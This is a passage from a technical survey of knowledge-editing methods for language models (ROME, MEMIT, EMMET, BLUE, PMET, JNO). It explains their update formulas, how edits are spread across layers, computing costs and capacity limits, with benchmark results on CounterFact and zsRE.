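$\rho$ can vary widely between facts in the same model because it is large for keys in directions that existing keys rarely use. In *MetaKE*, Liu, Gao and Wu (2026) calculated $\rho$ for 500 requested edits. The 95th percentile was 48.9 times the 5th on zsRE, and four to five times the 5th on CounterFact. If two facts had $\rho$ values of 1 and 49, the same $\lambda$ would deliver 50% of the first fact's residual and 98% of the second's. The search for the target value normally ignores this difference, but MetaKE adjusts each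 target using an estimate of what the weight update will do with it.

On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ steadily improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalisation. The combined score was highest when $\lambda$ was around 10,000.

### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT, as published, also divides each edit among several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. Meng and colleagues chose them with a variant of causal tracing on 501 facts that GPT-J knew. They restored one hidden state at the last subject token, as before, but kept the feed-forward outputs at that token fixed at their noisy values. In the early layers, restoring the state now helped much less, which showed that its effect had depended on the feed-forward blocks. The difference shrank after layer 8.

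Their reason for using several layers was earlier evidence that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. The procedure runs as follows:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a target $z$ for the hidden state after layer 8, at the last token of the subject. With this state in place, the model gives the new answer. On GPT-J the search takes 25 steps and may move the state by at most three quarters of its original length.
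2. Starting at layer 3, the editor runs the model on the subjects and collects the keys entering that layer's $W_{out}$.
3. It measures how far the current state after layer 8 still is from $z$, and divides this gap by the number of layers left to edit, including the current one.
4. It uses the result as the residual in MEMIT's formula, updates the layer for all the facts together, and moves up one layer.

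The target is a hidden state rather than a feed-forward output because all six layers add to that state. The editor has to collect new keys after editing each layer. An edit to layer 3, for example, changes the input to layer 4, so keys taken from the unedited model would no longer match.

Dividing the remaining gap by 6, then 5, then 4, and so on gives every layer an equal share of the original gap. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap and leaves five sixths. Layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, which is again a sixth of the original, and so on up to layer 8, which closes the rest. PMET instead divides by the square root of the number of layers left, which gives the early layers a larger share.

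The layers contribute equal shares only if each one delivers all of its residual and the layers above pass the change on intact. MEMIT's soft fit generally delivers less than the full residual. The last column below shows what would happen if every layer delivered only 0.556 of its residual, as in the toy example.

| Layer | Fraction of the gap it should close | Gap left, full delivery | Gap left, 0.556 delivered |
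|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 | 0.833 | 0.907 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.667 | 0.807 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.566 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 0.167 | 0.409 |
| 8 | all | 0 | 0.182 |

Because each layer works on the remaining gap, later layers make up part of what earlier ones missed. In this example, six layers close 82% of the gap, while a single layer would close 56%. But the later layers change more than the earlier ones, so the edit is no longer evenly spread.

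When Meng and colleagues tried five sets of layers in GPT-J, using more layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity. Editing late layers, or attention instead of the feed-forward blocks, gave considerably worse results.

*Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* argues that the early layers' shares are mostly wasted. In one experiment on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, the researchers left the weights unchanged and added a single layer's share directly to that layer's feed-forward output. The last layer's share raised the new answer's probability by almost 100 percentage points, while the first layer's share raised it by less than 10 points in all three models. This is a harsh test of the early layers, because MEMIT isn't designed to produce the new answer from a sixth of the change alone.

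A second experiment is more persuasive. The researchers gave each layer its own target, found by a separate search, and counted the search steps each layer needed after the layers below it had been edited. In both models, once the first two layers had been edited to their own targets, the rest needed almost no steps. The averages in GPT-J were 10.5 steps for layer 3, 1.7 for layer 4, and almost none for the other four. In Llama-3 they were 25, 11.1, 0.6, 0 and 0.

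They therefore proposed BLUE, which edits only the first and last layers of the range and computes a separate target for each. They tested it on Llama-3 with 2,000 CounterFact facts, written in 20 successive batches of 100. BLUE raised MEMIT's efficacy from 65.7 to 99.6 and its specificity from 51.6 to 83.8. On GPT-J, where MEMIT already had an efficacy of 98.6, the main gain was in specificity, from 63.6 to 74.6. Both tests used successive batches, so they don't show how much BLUE would improve a single batch.

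### EMMET: exact targets for a whole batch

Gupta and colleagues asked whether a batch edit needs MEMIT's soft fit at all. EMMET minimises the same preservation cost as ROME, but with one condition for every fact in the batch:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|\Delta K_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta K = R$$

The derivation follows ROME's, with one vector of Lagrange multipliers per fact. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix $\Lambda$, setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta C_0 = \Lambda K^T$, so $\Delta = \Lambda K^TC_0^{-1}$. Putting this into the condition $\Delta K = R$ gives $\Lambda = R\,(K^TC_0^{-1}K)^{-1}$, and the update is

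$$\Delta = R\,(K^TC_0^{-1}K)^{-1}K^TC_0^{-1}$$

With one fact, $K$ is a single column $k$ and $R$ is a single residual. The matrix $K^TC_0^{-1}K$ is then the number $k^TC_0^{-1}k$, so multiplying by its inverse is division, and the formula is the same as ROME's. With the two toy facts, the formula gives the weights (1, 0), which return 1 for both keys.

The inverse exists only if no edited key is a combination of the others. Gupta and colleagues rarely saw this condition fail, but the matrix was often so close to having no inverse that rounding errors became large. They fixed this by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry before inverting.

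That small addition changes what EMMET is. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, a 2026 paper on recovering the edited subjects from a weight change, rewrites MEMIT's update in an equivalent form:

$$\Delta = R\,(I + K^TC_0^{-1}K)^{-1}K^TC_0^{-1}$$

MEMIT's formula differs from EMMET's only in including the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding $\alpha I$ to EMMET's matrix gives exactly the update that MEMIT would compute with $C_0$ multiplied by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, EMMET is therefore MEMIT with a $\lambda$ ten times smaller, and it no longer fits its targets exactly.

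This also explains a result in the EMMET paper. When Gupta and colleagues varied $\lambda$, both methods reached the same best score, but EMMET needed a larger $\lambda$. They attributed this to EMMET's stricter treatment of the new facts. However, if the targets were exact, $\lambda$ would cancel out, as it does in ROME, and changing it would make no difference.

They had also hoped that fitting the targets exactly would do less damage to a model's other abilities, but EMMET and MEMIT did about equal damage in Llama-2-7B. Their suggested explanation is that exactness gains little because the key, an average over several random prefixes, is itself approximate. Judging by the algebra, another possible reason is that the EMMET they tested was also a soft fit.

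### Three differences behind the word "batch"

The published versions of ROME and MEMIT differ in three ways, so a direct comparison can't isolate the effect of any one. Gupta and colleagues separated two of these differences, how each method treats its targets and how many layers it edits, by running both methods on one layer and on several.

| Method as published | Targets | Layers | Facts solved together |
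|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | exact | one | one |
| MEMIT | squared error | several | many |
| EMMET | exact, apart from the added 0.1 | one or several | many |

The choice between exact and approximate targets is a matter of degree. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* puts separate weights on the new facts and the old keys in MEMIT's objective. The solution becomes that of ROME or EMMET as the weight on the new facts grows without limit, and approaches AlphaEdit as the weight on the old keys does. AlphaEdit, a method from 2024, allows changes only in directions the existing keys don't use.

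Solving for many facts together doesn't require having them all at the start, because the same paper's sequential version of MEMIT reaches the joint solution one fact at a time. For each new fact with key $k$ and value $v$, the update to the current matrix $W$ is

$$\Delta = (v - Wk)\,k^TA^{-1}$$

Here $A$ is $C_0$ plus the outer products of all the keys edited so far, including the new one. For the two toy facts, MEMIT's joint solution is (0.273, 0.364). Adding the facts one at a time gives the same weights: the first update gives (0.111, 0.444), and the second adds (0.162, −0.081). The negative number partly reverses the first fact's increase to the second weight. If $A$ left out the first key, the second update would be (0.178, 0), without this correction. In theory, then, the harm from writing facts one at a time comes from leaving the earlier keys out of $A$, although rounding errors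 can still build up over a long series.

### Single edits with ROME and MEMIT

If MEMIT's update for one fact is a smaller version of ROME's, the two should perform similarly whenever $\rho$ is large. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CounterFact facts, writing one at a time into a single layer and scoring each edit by comparing probabilities. For ROME they used a variant called R-ROME. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives R-ROME a combined score of 92.2 on single edits, compared with 89.3 for the original ROME.

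| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 97.9 | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.9 | 75.2 | 89.5 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 100.0 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 92.3 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.1 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 100.0 | 96.7 | 80.8 | 91.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 99.6 | 91.7 | 82.8 | 90.9 |

ROME and MEMIT scored nearly the same on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On Llama-2, ROME generalised better and MEMIT disturbed fewer neighbouring facts, which is the pattern expected from a smaller update. On paraphrases, the new answer's probability also exceeded the old one's by more with ROME (68.7 percentage points on average) than with MEMIT (57.8).

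When both methods spread their edits over five layers of Llama-2, the difference disappeared. Generalisation was 98.1 for ROME and 98.0 for MEMIT, and specificity was 77.6 and 77.8. The later layers most likely completed the part of each edit that MEMIT's soft fit had left unfinished in the earlier ones.

In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) later ran EMMET and MEMIT over several layers with one fact per update and didn't find the same agreement. EMMET had higher generalisation and MEMIT had higher specificity on both models tested. On Llama-2, generalisation was 98.5 for EMMET and 89.4 for MEMIT, and specificity was 59.0 and 60.8. On GPT-2 XL, generalisation was 94.0 and 86.6, and specificity was 65.6 and 71.1. The direction of these differences fits the algebra, but their size evidently depends on settings such as $\lambda$, so the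 scores are not fixed properties of the methods.

Meng and colleagues had seen the same trade-off on GPT-J when writing only a few facts, and they also attributed ROME's better generalisation to its exact targets. But they compared ROME editing one layer with MEMIT editing six. When both methods edit one layer of GPT-J, there is almost no difference between them.

ROME and MEMIT again perform similarly on single edits to newer models. *LOKI* (2026), which proposes a rival editor, reports results for 1,000 separate zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Efficacy was 99% for both methods, generalisation was 96% for ROME and 97% for MEMIT, and specificity was 96% and 98%. On Mistral-7B, ROME wrote 79% of the facts and MEMIT 81%, while ordinary fine-tuning wrote 99% but did much more damage to unrelated facts. Both editors ran on Mistral with default settings, so better tuning might have helped.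 *MEMOIR* (2025) contains the same single-edit figures for Llama-3, so the two papers count as one measurement.

These comparisons are hard to interpret partly because one editor may be making stronger edits. *Beyond Update Counts* (2026) compares MEMIT and ROME at settings chosen to make their edits about equally strong. After four single edits in a row, the two had raised the log-probability of the new answers by similar amounts, 7.98 with MEMIT and 7.52 with ROME. On the main measure, the score on neighbouring facts, MEMIT was 3.4 percentage points higher, but the uncertainty range included zero. A secondary measure did show a difference, with MEMIT changing the model's top-ranked next token on 6.6% of the test queries and ROME on 14.7%. MEMIT may therefore disturb the model less at equal strength, though the main result was inconclusive.

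### Computing cost

Most of the time in a large edit goes into finding the target values. On one A6000 graphics card, Meng and colleagues needed 6.5 hours to find 10,000 targets for GPT-J and another 0.9 hours to compute and apply the weight changes. ROME took 12.3 hours for the same facts, or about four seconds each. Ordinary fine-tuning took 29 minutes, and MEND took 98 seconds, not counting its training.

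MEMIT could be made faster by searching for its targets in parallel, which is possible because it finds every target in the unedited model. The original code ran these searches one after another. With ROME, each search has to wait for the previous edit.

The slowest part of applying the edit is inverting $C_0 + KK^T$. This matrix has one row for each entry in a key, which makes 16,384 rows in GPT-J, and the work grows roughly with the cube of that number. With the rewritten form of MEMIT's formula, an editor can invert $C_0$ once and reuse the result, so each update needs only the inverse of a matrix with one row per fact. That matrix is only 100 by 100 for 100 facts, but the saving is much smaller for 10,000 facts because the matrix is then 10,000 by 10,000.

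The saving matters most in mixture-of-experts models, which have many feed-forward blocks, or experts, in each layer and use only a few of them for each token. Updating all the experts jointly requires inverting a matrix whose size is the key length times the number of experts. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) uses the same identity to invert a far smaller matrix instead, in every layer that MEMIT edits.

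ROME, MEMIT and EMMET all need $C_0$ before the first edit. The usual sample is 100,000 Wikipedia texts, or about 44 million tokens according to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, and each token gives one key in each edited layer. Collecting these keys on a single A6000 took about 36 hours for the six edited layers of GPT-J and 40 hours for five layers of Llama-2-7B.

Faster hardware reduces this time. Higher layers take longer because the model has to run through all the layers below them. *LOKI* estimates 13 minutes for the lowest layer of Llama-3-8B on an H200 and 80 minutes for the highest. All 32 layers would take about 25 hours, or 56 hours on an older A100. The software behind these estimates processes the whole sample again for every layer, so some of that time is repeated work.

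$C_0$ can be inverted with far fewer than 44 million keys. For GPT-J, the minimum is 16,384 independent keys. Gupta, Lu and colleagues tried samples of that size and small multiples of it, with batches of 1 to 1,024 facts.

For single edits to GPT-J, EMMET's combined score fell from 89.7 with the full sample to 50.5 with the bare minimum. It recovered to 87.7 with twice the minimum, which is less than 0.1% of the original tokens. Llama-2 needed a larger sample. MEMIT scored 79.0 with the full sample, 65.0 with twice the minimum and 83.8 with ten times the minimum. In batches of fewer than ten facts, the smaller samples sometimes gave a matrix with no inverse, because many of Llama-2's keys are nearly linear combinations of one another. Adding a small term, like the one in EMMET, solved this.

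They recommend a sample ten times the minimum size, which is still under 0.4% of the original sample and cuts the preparation to a few minutes. They tested this only on previously unedited models, using CounterFact's measures, so there is less evidence that a small sample is safe for users who plan a long series of edits or care about the model's wider abilities.

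## How many facts one update can hold

MEMIT's formula accepts a batch of any size, but the matrices it edits have a fixed size. Beyond some batch size, the new facts must start to interfere with each other or with what the model has already learned.

### Ten thousand facts in GPT-J

Meng and colleagues looked for that point by writing CounterFact facts into GPT-J in 17 quantities, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000. They first removed conflicting edits, which gave different new answers for the same subject and relation. They tested MEMIT, ROME, MEND and fine-tuning of a single layer with a penalty meant to limit forgetting.

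MEND worked for one fact and was already failing at six. ROME held up to about 10 facts and began to degrade at 32. These are the scores at 10,000, judged by comparing probabilities:

| 10,000 CounterFact edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 67.6 |
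| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 | 23.1 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 85.8 |

MEMIT wrote nearly all the facts into the model, and most of them carried over to paraphrases. Specificity fell by 9.8 points, while fluency barely dropped. Fine-tuning had slightly higher efficacy but, judging by its fluency score, left the model unable to write normal text. MEND preserved specificity only because it hardly changed the model.

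ROME's three scores near 50 are consistent with a model whose output no longer depends on the prompt, and don't mean that it held half the facts. To pass an efficacy test, the model must rate the new answer likelier than the old one. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts use the same two answers, but the old one must be likelier. If the prompt makes no difference, the same answer is likelier in both tests, so the two scores must add up to 100. With thousands of different answer pairs, both should be near 50. Another of Meng and colleagues' measures supports this reading. They compared the model's free text about each subject with Wikipedia text about the new answer, and the similarity score was 29.4 for unedited GPT-J, 40.1 after MEMIT and 3.3 after ROME. The ROME model's combined score is still well above the unedited model's.

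On zsRE, where the model's top-ranked answer has to match, the damage is easier to see.

| GPT-J, 10,000 zsRE edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

After ROME's edits, GPT-J answered fewer questions about the edited facts correctly than it had before, and it got almost no unrelated questions right.

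Meng and colleagues also used MEMIT to write 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-NeoX, which has more than three times as many weights as GPT-J. The edited model scored 97.2 for efficacy and 82.2 for generalisation, and its specificity fell from 81.6 to 70.8. All three scores are lower than GPT-J's, so the larger model did not hold the facts better. However, the search for each target could move the hidden state by up to 75% of its length in GPT-J but only 30% in GPT-NeoX, which may have made the GPT-NeoX edits weaker.

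Fine-tuning and MEND were much faster than MEMIT and ROME, but neither left the model usable. GPT-J fit on one 48 GB graphics card, while GPT-NeoX needed two.

Most practical uses would involve far fewer facts than this. In one demonstration, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J to include the results of the November 2022 elections for the US Congress and state governors, around 500 seats. Efficacy was 100% and generalisation 94%. In another, they added the constellations of 289 stars, which raised the model's accuracy on those stars from 53% to 86%. This is weaker than the efficacy at 10,000 facts would suggest, possibly because naming the right constellation is harder than ranking it above one wrong answer.

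### One batch against 10,000 single edits

The experiment behind these tables changed several things at once, so the tables don't show that MEMIT's update rule itself can hold a thousand times as many facts as ROME's. MEMIT solved for all 10,000 facts together and spread the change over six layers. ROME made 10,000 updates in a row, all to layer 5, and computed each one without accounting for the facts already written. Meng and colleagues suspected that the repeated updates mattered. They suggested that fine-tuning had beaten ROME and MEND on zsRE because it applied its objective only once.

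EMMET keeps ROME's objective but solves for the whole batch together. Gupta and colleagues ran EMMET and MEMIT on a single layer of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, with batches of 4 to 10,000 CounterFact facts, and the two methods had almost the same scores throughout. On Llama-2, MEMIT did slightly better when they edited one layer, and EMMET did slightly better when they edited several. EMMET adds a small term for numerical stability, which means its edits don't have to match their targets exactly, so these results don't test perfectly exact editing. They still show that an editor very close to ROME can write thousands of facts if it writes them jointly.

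Their GPT-J experiments edited layer 5, the same layer as Meng and colleagues' ROME edits. MEMIT still worked with up to 4,096 facts in that layer, whereas ROME performed poorly after 32. The number of layers can't explain that gap, since both methods edited only one, and EMMET's curves suggest that the choice between exact and soft targets explains little of it. The main remaining difference is that MEMIT writes the facts together, while ROME writes them one at a time. ROME's original code also had a fault in how it used keys, which R-ROME corrects. That fault may have made the decline start earlier, but it can't fully explain it, since the corrected version also failed in Yang and colleagues' test of 1,000 sequential edits.

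### What several layers add

Gupta and colleagues compared MEMIT on one layer with MEMIT on several. Editing one layer worked for batches of up to about 256 facts on Llama-2-7B, 1,024 on GPT-2 XL and 4,096 on GPT-J. For larger batches, spreading the edit over five or six layers gave better scores on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but didn't help on Llama-2.

These ceilings are rough. Each batch size was about four times the previous one, so a ceiling of 256 could be anywhere between 256 and 1,024. The largest sizes also had few runs, with two batches of 4,096 and one of 10,000.

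Llama-2's low limit may be due as much to the settings used as to the model. Gupta and colleagues took the layers and other settings from earlier work. They used layer 5 for Llama-2, but a later search found that layer 1 worked better for single edits. Gupta and colleagues also found that GPT-J, the source of MEMIT's best-known results, was easier to edit than the other two models and therefore not the best model for judging an editor.

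Extra layers make up for what earlier layers missed and also provide different keys, because each layer transforms the subject's hidden state differently. Two subjects that are hard to tell apart in layer 4 may be easier to separate in layer 6.

### More facts than dimensions

No choice of settings lets an edit to $W_{out}$ in GPT-2 XL match more than 6,400 arbitrary targets exactly. Each key has 6,400 numbers, so each row of $W_{out}$ has 6,400 weights, and every fact adds one equation that the row must satisfy. If the keys are independent, the row can satisfy up to 6,400 equations at once, whatever the targets. With 10,000 facts, at least 3,600 of the keys must be combinations of the others, so the matrix's outputs for the other keys determine its outputs for these.

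The toy matrix with two weights reaches this point at the third fact. The weights (1, 0) return the required output of 1 for the first two facts, whose keys are (1, 1) and (1, 0). If a third fact has the key (0, 1) and also needs an output of 1, any weights that return 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 2 for their sum, (1, 1), so no pair of weights can satisfy all three facts.

EMMET's formula has to invert $D = K^TC_0^{-1}K$, which has one row and one column per fact. Here $D$ is a three-by-three matrix of rank two, so it has no inverse. Adding 0.1 to its diagonal gives it one, but the result is then a compromise:

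| Three facts, two weights | Output for (1,1) | Output for (1,0) | Output for (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EMMET with 0.1 added | 1.238 | 0.545 | 0.693 |
| MEMIT | 0.824 | 0.235 | 0.588 |

The same happens on a larger scale with 10,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. If $\alpha$ is the number added to the diagonal, the update changes the outputs for the edited keys by

$$\Delta K = R\,(D + \alpha I)^{-1}D$$

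Each eigenvector of $D$ is a weighted combination of the facts. If its eigenvalue is $d$, the update delivers the fraction $d/(d+\alpha)$ of the residual along that combination, which is close to 1 when $d$ is much larger than $\alpha$. But $D$ now has 10,000 rows and a rank of at most 6,400, so at least 3,600 of its eigenvalues are zero, and the update delivers none of the residual along those combinations. MEMIT's update is the case $\alpha = 1$, so the same limit applies in each layer. If the residuals pointed in random directions, a single layer would fail to deliver at least 36% of their total squared length.

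An edit can lose a good part of its residual and still pass the test, because the new answer only has to rank above the old one. Memory theory shows how much less demanding that is. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) asks how many associations a single matrix can store when each input has to be linked to the right one of many candidate outputs. For inputs and outputs with $d$ dimensions, the maximum number $p$ satisfies

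$$\frac{p \log p}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

With $d = 1{,}600$ and a natural logarithm, $p$ is about 110,000. If each output had to equal an arbitrary target vector exactly, the same matrix could store only 1,600 facts. The formula assumes an idealised matrix that stores nothing else, so it doesn't predict how many edits GPT-2 XL can hold, but it does show that 6,400 limits the number of exact targets and not the number of facts.

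The dimension limit can't explain the ceilings that Gupta and colleagues found on one layer either. Llama-2-7B's keys have 11,008 numbers, many more than GPT-2 XL's, yet its ceiling was lower. A more likely cause is that many keys are nearly, but not exactly, combinations of one another. An exact solution then exists, but it requires very large weight changes. Suppose the toy matrix has to return 1 for the key (1, 1) and 0 for the key (1, 0.9). The only solution is (−9, 10), which also changes the output for the existing key (2, 0) from 0 to −18.

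The general rule follows from subtracting one fact's equation from the other's. If $\hat{W}k_1 = v_1$ and $\hat{W}k_2 = v_2$, then

$$\|v_1 - v_2\| \le \|\hat{W}\|\,\|k_1 - k_2\|$$

where $\|\hat{W}\|$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. When two subjects have similar keys but need very different values, the matrix has to stretch the small difference between the keys into a large one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, prove a version of this inequality for whole groups of related facts.

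### Newer models, and the first score to fall

*Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* repeats the test of editing 10,000 CounterFact facts in one batch and adds Llama-3-8B. Its GPT-J scores are within two points of Meng and colleagues' original scores. The table compares its results with single-edit scores, which come from Gupta and colleagues for the two older models and from *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* for Llama-3. The row for 1,000 facts comes from Huang and colleagues.

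| MEMIT on CounterFact | Facts in the update | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 76.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 10,000 | 79.6 | 65.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-J | 1 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 82.0 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 98.7 | 87.1 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | about 100 | about 98 | about 86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 97.7 | 83.5 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 93.5 | 74.1 | 84.2 |

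Generalisation falls earlier and further than efficacy or specificity. On Llama-3, at 1,000 facts, generalisation has dropped by about 15 points, efficacy by two and specificity not at all. At 10,000 facts, generalisation has dropped by about 24 points on Llama-3, 32 on GPT-2 XL and 10 on GPT-J. Only on GPT-J does specificity fall by nearly as much, about eight points. The Llama-3 rows come from three research groups that used different settings, which could explain differences of a few points between rows but not such a large drop in generalisation.

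This is probably because the new answer has a smaller lead over the old one on paraphrases. Even a single edit raises the new answer's probability much less on a paraphrase than on the original prompt. If an update that holds many facts delivers a smaller part of each residual, the new answer will fall below the old one on paraphrases first.

GPT-2 XL is also the only one of these models with fewer key dimensions than facts, and it lost by far the most efficacy. Llama-3-8B's keys have 14,336 dimensions and GPT-J's have 16,384, so the models rank in the same order by efficacy as by key size. This could easily be a coincidence, since there are only three models and Llama-2 is a counterexample on one layer.

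A stronger edit can recover much of the lost generalisation. BLUE, which edits only the first and last layers of the range, raised MEMIT's generalisation at 10,000 facts from 74.1 to 93.8 on Llama-3, but specificity fell from 84.2 to 79.3. On GPT-J, generalisation rose ten points and specificity fell nine, which left the combined score slightly lower than without BLUE. PMET similarly trades specificity for generalisation.

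At 1,000 facts, the same improvement seems to have almost no side effects. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3, BLUE raised generalisation from 83.5 to 94.2, and specificity stayed at 89. Llama-3 had room for stronger edits at this scale, but at 10,000 facts they harmed neighbouring facts. The effect of storing more facts in the weights may therefore show up less in any one score than in how much improving that score lowers another.

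Huang and colleagues also propose a method, JNO, that changes how the editor chooses its targets. For each request, JNO collects related facts that should change too and others that should stay the same. It then searches for all the new targets together, penalising changes that move apart the values of facts with similar keys, and penalising residuals more heavily when their keys resemble those of facts to preserve. If the targets don't produce the right answers, JNO skips the request. On Llama-3, it skipped 1.5% of CounterFact requests, which still counted in the scores.

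Tests on Llama-3-8B used joint batches of 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 requests. As the batches grew, MEMIT and the other existing editors generally declined faster than the versions with JNO's targets, which stayed comparatively stable. At 1,000 requests, with MEMIT's formula used for the weight change in both cases, JNO's targets raised generalisation from 83.5 to 94.4 and specificity from 89.2 to 90.5. Combining JNO's targets with BLUE gave 97.8 for generalisation and 90.8 for specificity.

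These batches are not quite comparable with the others because every editor in the study received the related facts along with each request, so an update for 1,000 requests held more than 1,000 facts. Some of the extra facts were included so that the update would preserve them, which may be why MEMIT's specificity is higher at 1,000 requests than for single edits in the earlier study.

The same researchers wrote all 839 requests from another dataset, RippleEdits, into Llama-3 in a single update. RippleEdits tests what else should change after an edit and what should stay the same. MEMIT wrote 94.5% of the requested facts. It scored between 36 and 59 on three tests of knowledge that should have changed as a consequence, and 41 and 35 on two tests of knowledge that should have stayed the same. JNO's targets raised the last two scores to 65 and 55. CounterFact's specificity prompts miss much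 of this damage because they are all about other subjects.

### Smaller batches under a stricter rule

All the CounterFact scores so far come from probability comparison. When the new answer has to be the model's top choice, the decline starts much earlier. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, applied that rule to batches of 100, 300 and 500 facts. These are the efficacy scores for Mistral-7B, on zsRE and on a set of counterfactual statements built from Wikidata:

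| Mistral-7B | zsRE, 100 | zsRE, 300 | zsRE, 500 | Counterfactual, 100 | Counterfactual, 300 | Counterfactual, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 91.7 | 84.3 | 83.6 | 90.2 | 78.9 | 72.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 85.1 | 73.2 | 57.5 | 80.3 | 48.6 | 38.7 |
| ROME | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

MEMIT lost 18 points on the counterfactual statements as the number of facts rose from 100 to 500. Its performance fell less on Qwen2.5-7B, where efficacy on zsRE went from 95.4 to 91.1 over the same range. ROME has no formula for editing a batch, so its scores presumably come from edits made one after another rather than together, the same mismatch as in the MEMIT paper.

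AlphaEdit's results are more surprising, because this newer method does much better than MEMIT when batches arrive in sequence. In one large batch it does worse than MEMIT, both here and on Llama-3 with 10,000 CounterFact facts, where its efficacy was 88.9 against MEMIT's 93.5. The dimension limit may be the reason. AlphaEdit changes only unused directions, which protects old knowledge but leaves less room for new facts.

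Liu and colleagues' own method instead spreads the facts across more weights. It applies MEMIT's formula to attention matrices as well as feed-forward ones, with attention receiving 10% of the change in Mistral and 30% in Qwen. With 500 counterfactual statements in Mistral, its efficacy was 77.8, compared with 72.2 for MEMIT. It still lost about 15 points as the number of facts rose from 100 to 500, so the extra matrices only partly relieved the crowding.

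The specificity scores in this study suggest that edits damage unrelated answers before efficacy falls far. Liu and colleagues define specificity as the share of unrelated prompts on which the model gives the same prediction as before the edits, so an unedited model would score 100. MEMIT's score on Mistral with zsRE was 33.9 after 100 facts and 32.8 after 500. Taken literally, these scores mean that most of the damage came with the first 100 facts and that adding 400 more made little difference. Pohl and colleagues tested several editors on several datasets and also found that editing scores generally drop as batches grow.

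## PMET: better recall at some cost to other facts

When a batch grows large, generalisation falls before the other scores do. PMET (Precise Model Editing in a Transformer), released in 2023, recovers some of that loss. It uses MEMIT's formula for the weight change but searches for a different kind of target and makes more of the change in the lower layers.

### Two adjustments, one of them written

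MEMIT's search adjusts a hidden state that includes the attention output, but MEMIT writes the whole adjustment into feed-forward matrices. In *PMET*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this is imprecise because the adjusted state contains information that the feed-forward block doesn't have to supply.

In first attempts that adjusted only the feed-forward output, the search sometimes got stuck before it reached the new answer. PMET therefore searches for two adjustments at once, $\delta^a$ for the attention output and $\delta^m$ for the feed-forward output. It then discards $\delta^a$ and uses the feed-forward output plus $\delta^m$ as the target value.

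Discarding $\delta^a$ is reasonable if attention weights don't need to change to store a new fact. To support that assumption, Li and colleagues ran GPT-J on 1,209 factual statements. At every layer, they compared the last token's incoming state with the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, measuring the angle between the vectors and the overlap between the top 50 tokens for each. Both outputs kept shifting in the first 15 layers. After that, the direction of the feed-forward output stabilised while the attention output kept changing. They concluded that attention mainly applies general patterns for extracting knowledge and stores few facts.

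This evidence is indirect. PMET edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, below the point where the two blocks start to differ. It edits at the last token of the subject, whereas the measurements come from the last token of the whole statement. Also, a block whose output keeps changing could still store facts.

The algebra suggests that the two adjustments are interchangeable in GPT-J. The attention and feed-forward blocks of a layer work in parallel, and the layer adds both outputs to the state, so later layers receive only the sum, $\delta^a + \delta^m$, and both adjustments have the same gradient. If they start at zero and take the same steps, they stay equal until one of them reaches its size limit, which is three quarters of the original output's length. PMET would then write only about half of the change that produced the new answer. The adjustments are not interchangeable in models such as Llama,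 where the attention output also feeds into the same layer's feed-forward block.

### Dividing by the square root

Where MEMIT divides the remaining gap by the number of layers left to edit, PMET divides it by the square root of that number:

$$R^{l} = \frac{V - W_0K}{\sqrt{L - l + 1}}$$

Here $l$ is the current layer and $L$ the last one to edit. At layer 3 of GPT-J, six layers are left, so PMET tries to close $1/\sqrt{6}$ of the gap, or 41%, where MEMIT tries to close 17%. If every layer delivers its full residual, the work divides up like this:

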